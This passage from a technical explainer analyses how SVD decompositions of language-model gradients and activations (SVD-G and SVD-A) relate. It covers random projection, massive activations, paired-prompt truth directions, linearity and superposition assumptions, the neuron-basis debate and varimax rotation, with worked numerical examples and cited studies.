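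The first step of the multiplication computes Mᵀv, the sum of the gradients weighted by the entries of v. This equals the gradient of the weighted sum of the outputs, which one backward pass through the network can compute for a whole batch of examples. Adding up the batches gives a vector w with one entry per parameter. The second step computes Mw, the rate at which each output changes as the parameters move along w. Standard software can compute this in a forward pass, also in batches. Neither step requires holding the full set of gradients in memory.

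Repeating the multiplication is enough to find the first eigenvector. Each round scales the component of v along the jth column of U by σⱼ², so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates. If σ₁² is twice σ₂², ten rounds increase the first component relative to the second by a factor of 1,024. Lanczos iteration also uses the intermediate vectors. It makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones, then solves a small eigenvalue problem within the space they span to approximate several leading eigenvectors at once.

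Lin runs 2k steps to find k eigenvectors, and each step goes through the whole dataset. Finding 25 eigenvectors at each layer of Gemma therefore took 50 passes. That is practical for Lin's 1,024 examples, but by the same rule, finding 512 components in 60,000 film reviews would take 1,024 passes, whereas random projection needs only one gradient per review.

### Why high-curvature directions dominate

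The directions a model is most sensitive to may not be the ones that distinguish its behaviours. Suppose two kinds of example have the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1). With one example of each, the direction (1, 0) accounts for 200 of the total squared length of 202, but both examples have the same coefficient on it. The direction (0, 1), which distinguishes them, accounts for the other 2. Scaling the gradients to length 1 does not help, because it shrinks both entries of each gradient by the same factor.

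In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) argues that high-curvature directions obscure meaningful structure in raw gradients. Rosser therefore measures how far each gradient extends along each eigenvector of the curvature matrix and divides the result by √(λ + ε), where λ is the eigenvalue and ε is a small damping constant that prevents division by numbers close to zero. After this scaling, a step of a given size should change the loss by roughly the same amount in any direction.

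Without damping, this correction makes all non-zero singular values equal, so SVD can no longer rank directions by size. In the example, the average outer product has eigenvalues of 100 and 1, so the gradients become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and each direction accounts for exactly half of the total. The same happens with any M. Multiplying it by the inverse square root of MᵀM, which is called whitening, turns UΣVᵀ into UVᵀ, so every non-zero singular value becomes 1.

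Damping preserves both the directions and their ranking. With ε = 1, the average squared extents in the example become 100/101 and 1/2, so (1, 0) still comes first. If the curvature estimate comes from the same gradients as M, rescaling can narrow the gaps between components but cannot change which one comes first. Rosser estimates curvature with EKFAC, an approximation to the Fisher matrix that treats each weight matrix separately, and then scales the gradients to length 1. The result is not perfectly white, but if we ranked its directions with an SVD, the ranking might mostly reflect errors in the approximation. Rosser instead looks for directions such that each example can be described with only a few of them, a criterion that still works when all directions have the same variance.

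It is unclear whether SVD-G needs such a correction. Lin found that leading eigenvectors matched known features without one, so sensitive directions can also be meaningful. Lin also points out that influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects a prediction, multiply by the inverse of the curvature matrix. They therefore suppress the directions that SVD-G ranks first.

Rescaling is also riskier after random projection. The usual justification for projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that distances within a fixed set of points are roughly preserved. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that this guarantee is not enough when a method inverts the curvature matrix. Without damping, projection preserves influence scores only if the projected vectors have at least as many entries as the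 curvature matrix has non-zero eigenvalues. That number is typically close to the number of examples, so 16,192 entries would be too few for 60,000 reviews. With damping, the required length depends on the effective dimension, the sum of λ/(λ + ε) over all the eigenvalues, which can be much smaller. In the example above, the effective dimension is about 1.49.

### Turning a direction back into a parameter change

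None of the 16,192 entries in a projected direction belongs to a particular parameter. To test the direction on the model, one needs a vector u with an entry for every parameter, whose projection Au matches the projected direction h. There are about 22,000 unknowns for every equation, so infinitely many vectors fit perfectly. Compressed sensing chooses among them by assuming that the right one is sparse, with nearly all its entries at or close to zero. Matena and Raffel minimise

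‖u‖₁ + (1/2μ)‖Au − h‖²

where ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of u's entries, and μ sets the balance between sparsity and fit. Their algorithm starts with u at zero and repeats two steps. It adjusts u to reduce the mismatch, then moves every entry towards zero by a small amount, stopping at zero. This usually takes a few seconds at most.

Matena and Raffel expect sparsity because large models have more parameters than they need, so many derivatives are consistently negligible. They expect the directions for individual factors to be even sparser. *GraSS* (2025) reports many exact zeros in the gradients of networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Many language models use smoother functions, which tend to give small derivatives instead of exact zeros.

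Standard theory for random matrices suggests that 16,192 measurements can exactly recover a vector with 360 million entries only if fewer than about a thousand entries are non-zero. A factor that used just one parameter in 10,000 would involve 36,000 parameters. The recovered vector therefore probably only approximates the true direction, though it can still be useful. When Matena and Raffel added such vectors to the parameters, predictions changed more on a component's top examples than on random ones, including for SVD-G. If SVD-G's directions blend several factors, sparsity is a more doubtful assumption for SVD-G than for NPEFF, because a blend involves the parameters of every factor in it.

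Rosser avoids the assumption by projecting onto known curvature eigenvectors, which makes it possible to convert a direction back directly, minus whatever the projection discarded. SVD also allows a simpler route after random projection. Each direction is a weighted sum of the gradients:

vⱼ = (1/σⱼ) Σᵢ Uᵢⱼ g(xᵢ)

Projection changes the leading components little, so one can approximate their full-length directions by summing the original gradients, each scaled to length 1 as before, with weights computed from U and σⱼ in the SVD of the projected gradients. This requires computing the gradients again, and storing 512 full-length directions would take about 740 gigabytes. For a few directions of particular interest, one extra pass through the examples is enough.

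## Decomposing activations

An activation matrix is much easier to build than a gradient matrix. For each film review, one forward pass through SmolLM2-360M gives a vector of 960 numbers. This doesn't require choosing an output to differentiate or reversing a random projection. The remaining choices are which token and layer to take the vector from, and whether to scale and centre it.

### Building the matrix

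A 30-token prompt yields 30 residual stream vectors per layer, and Matena and Raffel keep only the one at the final token. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the final position reflects the whole prompt. It is also where the model predicts the label. In the film-review prompt, the final token is always the colon after "Sentiment", so it is the same in every example. Using the vector at the last word of each review would probably give components that partly sort the reviews by their last words.

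Matena and Raffel use the output of the residual stream, where the vector is about to become token scores. This ties the components closely to the model's answer, but information from earlier in the computation may have faded by then. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for the layer at which a single direction best separates true statements from false ones. In 14 small models, that layer was roughly a third to two-thirds of the way through the network. Activations can also be too early to use. Before the first layer of SmolLM2, the colon has the same vector in every review, so there is nothing to decompose. SVD-A takes about a second or less, so it is easy to try several layers.

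For SVD-A, Matena and Raffel reuse the activations from their sparse autoencoder experiments, scaled to length 1. They do not mention centring. The matrix has one row for each of the 60,000 reviews and 960 columns. It takes about 230 megabytes, compared with 3.9 gigabytes for the projected gradients.

SVD cannot produce more components than the layer's width, so Matena and Raffel kept all 960 on the two tasks where the other methods had more. These 960 perpendicular directions span the whole space, so the decomposition reproduces every activation exactly and only rotates the coordinates, without compressing anything. The activations barely extend along the last directions, but any percentage calculated over all 960 components gives those last directions as much weight as the first.

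One can test a direction by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model processes a new review, and observing how the label probabilities change. Because the direction describes activations, it does not correspond to any particular change in the weights. Matena and Raffel therefore left SVD-A out of the experiments in which they perturbed the parameters.

One can still construct a weight change indirectly. In *HeadEdit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edit the final activation h just before the unembedding matrix W_U converts it into token scores. If the columns of V are the chosen directions and α is the strength of the edit, then

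W_U(h − αVVᵀh) = (W_U − αW_UVVᵀ)h

Weakening the directions in the activation therefore has the same effect as editing the unembedding matrix. This changes how the model uses the directions, but it does not identify the weights that produced them. At a middle layer, getting the same effect would require editing every later matrix that reads from the residual stream.

### How gradient and activation similarity are related

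SVD's coefficients depend only on the inner products between examples, so comparing the inner products of gradients with those of activations shows how SVD-G and SVD-A differ. Consider a single linear layer at a single token position, with weight matrix W, incoming activation h and output a = Wh. Let f be the model output we differentiate, such as the log-probability of the predicted label, and let δ be the vector of derivatives of f with respect to a. Backpropagation computes δ by working back from f, so δ is often called the backward signal.

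Raising the weight in row r and column s by a tiny amount ε raises entry r of a by εhₛ, which changes f by εδᵣhₛ. The derivative for that weight is therefore δᵣhₛ, and the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product δhᵀ. For two examples, with the second marked by a prime, the inner product of the gradients is

Σᵣₛ (δᵣhₛ)(δ′ᵣh′ₛ) = (Σᵣ δᵣδ′ᵣ)(Σₛ hₛh′ₛ) = (δ·δ′)(h·h′)

The same holds for cosines, which are the inner products after scaling every vector to length 1. Suppose the activations of two reviews have a cosine of 0.8. If their backward signals have a cosine of 0.9, their gradients have a cosine of 0.72. If the backward signals have a cosine of 0.1, the gradients' cosine is 0.08. Two examples therefore have similar gradients only if the layer receives similar activations and the output depends on the layer's result in a similar way.

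Gradients can also carry irrelevant information, because the filter applies to pairs of examples, not to parts of an activation. If two reviews both mention Paris, this may raise h·h′ even if Paris has no bearing on the label, and the gradient similarity then rises too if the backward signals agree. Even an entry of h whose weights are currently zero contributes to the gradient, because the derivative measures how the loss would change if those weights changed.

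Each matrix's gradient is the sum of δhᵀ over all token positions, and the inner product of two full gradients adds up the contributions of all the matrices. SVD-G therefore draws on the whole computation, whereas SVD-A uses one layer at one position. Matena and Raffel argue that activations reflect behaviour less clearly because they contain much information that is irrelevant to the prediction. They also note that activations retain information about influences on other labels, which the gradient of the predicted label can miss.

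At the unembedding matrix, the two kinds of similarity can coincide exactly. The score, or logit, of token c is the inner product of the final activation h with row c of W_U. Suppose one differentiates this score, for the same c, on every example. Then δ is 1 in position c and 0 everywhere else, so δ·δ′ = 1 and

g(x)·g(x′) = h·h′

The gradient kernel equals the activation kernel, so SVD gives the same singular values and coefficients for the gradient and activation matrices. Each gradient direction is an activation direction placed in row c, with zeros in the other rows.

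This equality holds only if one differentiates the same token's score for every example. If one instead differentiates the score of each example's own predicted label, δ·δ′ is zero for any two examples with different predictions, however similar their activations. Unless singular values are tied, each component then involves examples with only one predicted label because of how the gradients were defined.

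Log-probabilities behave differently because they depend on all the labels' scores. With two labels, and p again the probability of the predicted one, δ is (1 − p) times either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Once scaled to length 1, the gradients have the same inner products as the scaled activations, apart from signs. On film reviews, SVD-G applied only to the unembedding matrix would therefore find the same components as SVD-A applied to the activations that enter it, with the signs of some coefficients reversed. Matena and Raffel's SVD-G excludes this matrix because they leave out the embedding parameters and SmolLM2 uses the same matrix for unembedding. Differences between their two baselines therefore come from earlier parts of the network.

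### Massive activations

In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream are enormous at certain token positions. These massive activations depend little on the text. Early layers produce them, and they cause later layers to attend heavily to those tokens. They are a problem for SVD because it weights each vector by its squared length. If one vector in a hundred is 50 times as long as the others, the long vectors account for 96 per cent of the total squared length.

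Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the first component's share of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, using centred activations from encyclopedia text. The share ranged from 70 to 99.9 per cent. They repeated the measurement without the first token of each text, where massive activations often occur.

| Model | First component's share, all tokens | Share without the first token |
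|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

SVD-A takes its vectors from the final token, which should largely avoid the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but not necessarily in the other three. Llama avoids it only with its usual input format. When Delisle and Tan omitted the special token that normally starts every text, Llama's first component still held 91 per cent after they excluded the first position. The share also varies with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 94 per cent at layer 3 and 93 per cent at layer 12, but only 11 per cent at the last layer. Matena and Raffel's choice of the final output may therefore have avoided most of the problem, although Delisle and Tan did not test SmolLM2.

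*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) used a set-up much closer to SVD-A. Lee asked Gemma 3 4B to classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and applied PCA to the activations at the final prompt token. At layer 12, the first component accounted for 92.2 per cent of the variance. Its coefficients were almost unrelated to the type of statement, but correlated with the lengths of the activation vectors at 0.99995. When Lee scaled the vectors to length 1 and repeated the analysis, the first component's share of the variance fell to 26.1 per cent. The sample is small and Lee does not trace the cause, but a single oversized entry in the vectors would produce this pattern, because it would largely determine both their length and the first component.

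Lee's result also shows that centring is not enough. Centring removes an oversized entry only if that entry is nearly constant. Suppose one entry has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, while the other 959 entries each have a standard deviation of 1. After centring, the large entry still accounts for 91 per cent of the total variance (10,000 of 10,959).

Scaling each vector to length 1 and then centring works much better in this example. After scaling, the large entry is close to 1 in every vector, so subtracting the mean removes nearly all of it. If the vectors are centred first, the large entry is still typically about 100, while the other entries together have a length of about 31, so the large entry still dominates most vectors after scaling. Scaling without centring, as Matena and Raffel appear to do, would leave such an entry in the first component.

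Another remedy is to ignore the first component, which requires no new computation. Delisle and Tan do something similar for sparse autoencoders. They remove the first component before training and add it back afterwards, because the language model does not work without it. In Pythia-160M, 4 per cent of the 50 most important autoencoder features reappeared in a second training run without this change, and 86 per cent did with it. Removing between 2 and 50 components gave between 74 and 90 per cent, so a single direction seems to cause most of the instability. The first component could still contain something useful in another model or layer, so it is sensible to check its correlation with vector length, as Lee did, before discarding it.

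Researchers can also discard unusually long vectors. In Qwen3-8B, excluding the 0.8 per cent of activations with more than five times the median length reduced the first component's share at layer 7 from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. In SVD-A this would mean discarding whole examples, since each has only one vector.

Massive activations take up only one of 512 components, but they make the variance figures easy to misread. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component could explain 99.9 per cent of the variance while capturing almost nothing about the content of the text, so Delisle and Tan set it aside when they compare PCA with sparse autoencoders. Gradients may have a similar problem, because the outer product δhᵀ contains every entry of h. Its severity would depend on the backward signals at the affected positions and on how much the normalisation before each layer shrinks the large entries.

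### Decomposing differences between paired prompts

A researcher looking for a particular property can write pairs of prompts that differ only in that property, subtract one prompt's activation from the other's, and decompose the differences. To find a truth direction, Vicidomini pairs "The Sun is a star." with "The Sun is a planet." and takes both activations at the full stop. Subtraction cancels much of what the sentences share, including their topic and any unusually large entry that has the same value in both activations. Vicidomini then runs an SVD on the differences without centring them and takes the first direction as the candidate truth direction.

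The calculation does not use the labels. Swapping the true and false sentences in a pair only changes the sign of that pair's row. Vicidomini points out that scrambling the labels within every pair would therefore leave the directions unchanged.

Vicidomini nevertheless declines to call the method unsupervised. Someone had to know the facts to write the pairs, and the pairing determines which sentences the algorithm contrasts. Labels are also needed afterwards to decide which end of the direction means "true" and to measure how well it works. As a tool for discovery, the method is quite different from SVD-A, because pairs that differ in truth direct the search towards truth and are unlikely to reveal an unrelated factor that nobody thought to look for.

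Vicidomini tested the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B on statements not used to find it. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 93.8 per cent of the time, compared with 98.9 per cent for a classifier trained with labels on the full activations. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts, the direction reached 79.2 per cent and the classifier 85.4. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the direction reached 63.8 per cent and the classifier 84.1. A single direction worked reasonably well on similar statements but poorly on a mixture, probably because the direction that separates true from false varies between types of statement.

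The full stop matters because without it the final token is the answer itself, such as "star" or "planet". Across six models, leaving it out reduced the average gap between the single direction and the trained classifier from 9.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Vicidomini attributes this to the direction picking up the identity of the answer word rather than to a real improvement. Even before the first layer, where the model has not yet computed anything, the score averaged 53.4 per cent instead of 50.

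Pairing also does not guarantee that the first component will be the intended one. Vicidomini added negated pairs, such as "The Sun is not a planet." and "The Sun is not a star.", to the affirmative ones. The first component then had a cosine of 0.157 with the general truth direction and 0.959 with a polarity direction, along which truth shifts activations one way in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones. Vicidomini fairly presents this as recovering polarity without polarity labels, but a researcher who took the first component as the truth direction would have been wrong.

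The result follows because changing the sign of a row does not change the directions SVD finds. The average true-minus-false difference for affirmative sentences had a cosine of −0.415 with the average for negated sentences. If these two vectors had length 1 and were the only rows of the matrix, the polarity direction (their difference) would account for 71 per cent of the total squared length, and the general truth direction (their sum) for 29 per cent.

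He and colleagues use a centred version. They pair a desirable and an undesirable completion of the same prompt, such as answering a question directly and calling an unnecessary tool. They subtract the average difference from every row, apply SVD, and keep up to eight directions. Centring makes the result depend on the labels, because swapping the completions in one pair changes the average, so Vicidomini's argument about scrambled labels does not apply to this version.

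Centring also removes whatever all the pairs have in common. He and colleagues want this to some extent, because it reduces the influence of format and tone, but the average difference may also contain the behaviour itself. If every pair differed by the same vector, centring would leave nothing to decompose. On a tool-use task, eight centred directions retained 79.6 per cent of the average difference's squared length in Gemma-3-4B, 62.1 per cent in Qwen3-4B and 43.0 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. When He and colleagues reserved one of Llama's eight directions for the average difference, the model's accuracy in deciding whether to call a tool rose from 65.6 to 66.8 per cent, and the proportion of necessary calls it made rose from 94.0 to 97.5 per cent.

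The directions affect behaviour. Editing them in Qwen3-4B's final activations reduced unnecessary tool calls from 97.8 to 52.9 per cent and raised the accuracy of its tool decisions from 57.0 to 66.1 per cent. Edits along random directions had almost no effect, even when the resulting change in token scores was the same size. He and colleagues chose the number of directions and the strength of the edit using a separate set of labelled examples, so their method needs more supervision than the pairing alone.

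## What the method assumes about linear structure

Every matrix has an SVD, so the calculation always returns components, whether or not the model contains factors that match them. Reading the components as behavioural factors assumes that factors add linearly, that a few of them carry most of the variation, and that they are perpendicular. It also assumes that the factors with the largest variance matter most, that a factor may have a negative coefficient, and that a single direction represents each factor on every example.

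### Adding factors together

Suppose praise in a review adds a vector a to the model's activation and signs of boredom add b. If a review with both gets a + b, two directions describe all the reviews. If the model represents "admired but dull" as a separate case, the activation may be a + b + c, and SVD then needs a third direction for the interaction. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, which favours additivity. But each layer's output is a nonlinear function of its input, so the combined effect of two factors may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

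Gradients can look additive and still mislead. Let the log-odds of "Positive" be the product of s, the strength of the opinion in the review, and t, the degree to which the model takes that opinion at face value. By the product rule,

∇(st) = t∇s + s∇t

If a model's output is the product of opinion strength s and sincerity t, its gradient is t∇s + s∇t. This is a weighted sum of two directions, as SVD requires, but each factor's direction is weighted by the value of the other factor. The top examples for the part of the model that computes opinion strength would therefore be the most sincere reviews, and someone labelling the two parts from their top examples would swap the labels.

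### Recovering the space but not the factors

Even perfect additivity does not identify the factors. Suppose M = AB, where A holds the true coefficients (m rows, k columns) and each of the k rows of B is a true factor. For any invertible k × k matrix R,

M = (AR)(R⁻¹B)

If the product of coefficients A and factors B is exactly M, so is the product of AR and R⁻¹B for any invertible matrix R. More data of the same kind cannot show which pair is right. If A and B have rank k and there is no noise, SVD recovers the space that the factors span. The directions it returns within that space are the true factors only if the factors are perpendicular, the columns of A are perpendicular, and no two factors account for the same total squared length.

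The case of two factors shows what happens otherwise. Let b₁ and b₂ be vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, with each appearing alone on q examples. Then

MᵀM = q(b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ)

Since b₁·b₂ = cos θ, multiplying this matrix by the sum and the difference of the factors gives

MᵀM(b₁ + b₂) = q(1 + cos θ)(b₁ + b₂)

MᵀM(b₁ − b₂) = q(1 − cos θ)(b₁ − b₂)

SVD's directions therefore lie along the sum and the difference, with squared singular values q(1 + cos θ) and q(1 − cos θ). The earlier four-row example is this case with cos θ = 0.8.

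When the two factors are 60 degrees apart, the first component holds 75 per cent of the total squared length. Every example has the same coefficient on it, 0.87, so its top examples are an arbitrary mixture of the two kinds. On the second component, the coefficients are 0.5 and −0.5, so someone who reads the examples at both ends will find the two factors, although the direction matches neither. This does not work for three factors separated by equal angles of less than 90 degrees. The first direction is then their sum, and the other two singular values tie, so SVD can return any perpendicular pair of contrasts among the three.

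At 90 degrees, both squared singular values equal q, so any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane is a valid SVD solution. If two factors are equally common, being perpendicular therefore does not guarantee that SVD recovers them. The table gives results for other cases, including ones where some examples contain both factors at full strength.

| Angle between factors | Examples with b₁ only | With b₂ only | With both | First direction's distance from b₁ | Second direction's distance from b₂ |
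|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 100 | 100 | 0 | arbitrary | arbitrary |
| 90° | 100 | 100 | 10 | 45° | 45° |
| 90° | 400 | 100 | 10 | 2° | 2° |
| 60° | 100 | 100 | 0 | 30° | 60° |
| 60° | 400 | 100 | 0 | 7° | 37° |

In the second row, ten mixed reviews break the tie in favour of the sum and the difference of the two factors, which is the worst possible choice. The same ten reviews have little effect when one factor is four times as common as the other. In the last row, SVD finds the common factor almost exactly, but its second component is 37 degrees away from the rarer factor because the components must be perpendicular. The rarer factor's examples still have the highest coefficients on that component, 0.80 against −0.12 for the others. Top examples can therefore suggest the right name for a direction that would be a poor guide to editing the model.

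### How few factors carry most of the variation

In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) counts how many directions it takes to account for a given share of the total squared length of residual stream activations. The activations come from every token of a set of harmless queries and are not centred. Each vector has 2,560 entries in Gemma and Qwen and 2,048 in SmolLM3.

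| Model and layer | Queries | Directions for 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 10 | 5 | 26 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 50 | 4 | 45 | 306 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 100 | 4 | 45 | 398 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 500 | 5 | 61 | 688 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 25 | 500 | 199 | 468 | 1,288 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 16 | 500 | 363 | 723 | 1,602 |
| SmolLM3-3B, layer 27 | 500 | 500 | 825 | 1,492 |

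At layer 17 of Gemma, about five directions reach 90 per cent regardless of the number of queries. With 500 queries, it takes another 683 directions to add nine percentage points, so the activations would seem low-rank if judged only by the 90 per cent threshold. Massive activations probably explain the first few directions, since the data are uncentred and include every token. Every other layer in Ronchetti's table needs at least 66 directions to reach 90 per cent at 500 queries.

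The number of directions needed for 99 per cent also rises with sample size. Some of this growth is inevitable, because ten queries cannot span more dimensions than they have tokens. But the count at layer 17 rises from 398 to 688 between 100 and 500 queries, so it has not settled at a fixed number of factors. SVD-A's vectors should vary less because they all come from one position in a fixed prompt, so these counts do not estimate how many directions the film reviews would need.

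When variation is spread over hundreds of directions, truncation discards real factors, and the remaining directions may have such similar singular values that small changes in the data rotate them. This can happen even if each example is simple. For instance, if there are 1,000 perpendicular, equally common factors and exactly one is active on each example, each factor accounts for 0.1 per cent of the total variation, so capturing 90 per cent takes 900 components. SVD needs the number of factors to be small across the whole dataset, whereas sparse autoencoders only need few to be active on each example.

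### More features than dimensions

SVD can find at most 960 components in a 960-dimensional activation space because the components must be perpendicular, but the space can hold many more directions that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by using these slightly overlapping directions. The overlap means that reading one feature also picks up some of the others, but this interference stays small if few features are active at once.

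When there are more features than components, SVD must leave some out or combine them. For example, suppose three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and each is active by itself on q examples. Both squared singular values are then 1.5q, so the singular directions are arbitrary within the plane. If the first pointed along feature one, the three features would have coefficients of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 on it, and 0, 0.87 and −0.87 on the second. Feature one would seem to have its own component, while the other two would share the second with opposite signs. If both directions were rotated slightly, no feature would seem to have its own component.

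This is a stronger objection to SVD-A than to SVD-G. SmolLM2-360M has about 360 million parameters, so the number of examples or the length of the projected gradients limits SVD-G before the dimension of parameter space does. Gradient directions may still overlap because different factors use the same parameters, and the two-factor calculation then applies.

### Size and importance

A factor's contribution to the total squared length depends on how often it appears and on the square of its coefficient. A factor with a coefficient of 1 on 600 of 60,000 reviews contributes as much as one with a coefficient of 0.1 on all of them. SVD ranks the two equally, even if the first determines the label whenever it appears and the second never changes an answer.

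The scale of a quantity inside a network is also partly arbitrary. Suppose one weight produces an activation and a second weight multiplies it. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. The activation becomes ten times as large and counts a hundred times as much in SVD-A. SVD-G changes too, because the derivative for the first weight is divided by 10 and the derivative for the second is multiplied by 10. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore have different leading components.

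Trained transformers have very uneven scales, as massive activations illustrate. Caples points out on the forum LessWrong that mathematical accounts of the architecture give no reason to expect this. After ruling out other causes, Anthropic researchers hypothesised that the unevenness comes from Adam, a common optimiser that normalises its updates separately for each dimension. If they are right, SVD-A ranks directions partly by a by-product of training. Finding out whether a direction matters requires intervening on the model.

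### Negative coefficients

Some factors have two real ends, as Vicidomini's polarity direction does, but others are only present or absent. For example, a review either mentions photography or doesn't, so a score of −0.5 for mentioning it has no obvious meaning.

When factors only add, SVD can still use negative coefficients to describe examples through cancellation. In the 60-degree case above, SVD rebuilds a b₂ example by taking 0.87 of the sum direction, which includes some b₁, then subtracting 0.5 of the difference direction to remove it. The reconstruction is perfect, but neither component corresponds to anything the model did on that example. Non-negative methods avoid this, but they need two components to represent a factor with two ends.

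### Features that need several directions

The feature for one object may take up several dimensions. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a rabbit feature in vision models that occupies a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. It also describes an animation in which the model's activations move within a small subspace as a wolf walks. Goodfire interprets the subspace as tracking the wolf, its parts and its position in three dimensions. Goodfire chose these examples, so they show that such features occur but not how common they are.

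Suppose a model represents the months as twelve evenly spaced points on a circle around zero. With equally many examples for each month, SVD gives two components with equal singular values. One component might have January and July at its ends and the other April and October, but February–August and May–November would fit just as well. A researcher who interpreted each component separately would describe two seasonal contrasts and miss the single cyclical feature. Plotting the two sets of coefficients against each other would show the circle, but the researcher would first have to guess that the components belong together. Similar singular values are a hint, though unrelated components can have them too.

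Gradients have a version of this problem. Matena and Raffel assume that a factor always involves the same parameters, but SVD-G also requires those parameters to matter in consistent proportions. The gradients (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) involve the same two parameters but are perpendicular, so SVD would treat them as unrelated. Yet the same part of a model could produce both if it received different activations on the two examples.

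### Rotation and the neuron basis

Rotating the space in which the vectors lie does not change SVD's coefficients. If R is a rotation, so that RRᵀ = I, then

(MR)(MR)ᵀ = MRRᵀMᵀ = MMᵀ

Let M = UΣVᵀ be a matrix with one row per example. If an orthogonal matrix R rotates the coordinates, so that M becomes MR, then U and Σ stay the same, V becomes RᵀV, and the examples rank in the same order on each component. The ranking therefore does not depend on any special meaning that the original coordinates have.

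Activations in part of a transformer have a preferred basis. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network whose hidden units, or neurons, each apply a nonlinear function to their own input. Rotating the neurons' activations would mix them into quantities that the network never computes separately, but SVD would return the same coefficients. So if individual neurons correspond to behavioural factors, SVD cannot use that correspondence to find them.

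For several years, most researchers thought that individual neurons did not correspond to individual features, because many neurons looked polysemantic, or responsive to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several groups challenged this view in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons coming to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are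 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the cat and car neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, so Cammarata thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped contours.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a similar check on the older GPT-2 XL, in which Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons. The model had not changed, so the gap reflects better tools,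 a different standard, or both.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic, IBTimes UK reports. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture.

In the later *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) relied less on judging whether a neuron's top examples share a theme. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also generated descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to tell passages that would activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. They concede that some neurons are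 genuinely polysemantic.

Anthropic published the other study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on seemingly unrelated inputs, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This is narrower than the claim that each neuron has one meaning, but it bears more directly on behaviour.

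The evidence is good enough to conclude that ignoring the neuron basis probably makes decompositions of MLP activations worse. This evidence is much less relevant to SVD-A as Matena and Raffel use it, because they apply it to the residual stream, which is not made of neurons. Each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons adds its own vector to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, so those vectors could not all be perpendicular even if every neuron had one clear meaning.

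### Varimax rotation

Varimax, a procedure from factor analysis, keeps the space that SVD finds and looks for better axes within it. It rotates the k retained columns of a matrix to maximise

Σⱼ [ (1/m) Σᵢ rᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/m) Σᵢ rᵢⱼ²)² ]

where rᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j after the rotation. The bracket is the variance of the squared entries in a column, so varimax favours columns with a few large entries and many close to zero.

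In the two-factor case, the rows of U are (1, 1)/√(2q) for b₁ examples and (1, −1)/√(2q) for b₂ examples. Varimax rotates them by 45 degrees to (1, 0)/√q and (0, 1)/√q, up to order and sign. Applying the matching rotation to ΣVᵀ gives √q b₁ and √q b₂, which are the true factors apart from their length. This works at any angle between the factors, including 90 degrees, where SVD alone gives an arbitrary pair of directions, because rotating U lets the recovered directions be non-perpendicular. Rotating the coefficients UΣ instead would keep the directions perpendicular, so if the factors were 60 degrees apart, each direction would be 15 degrees from its factor.

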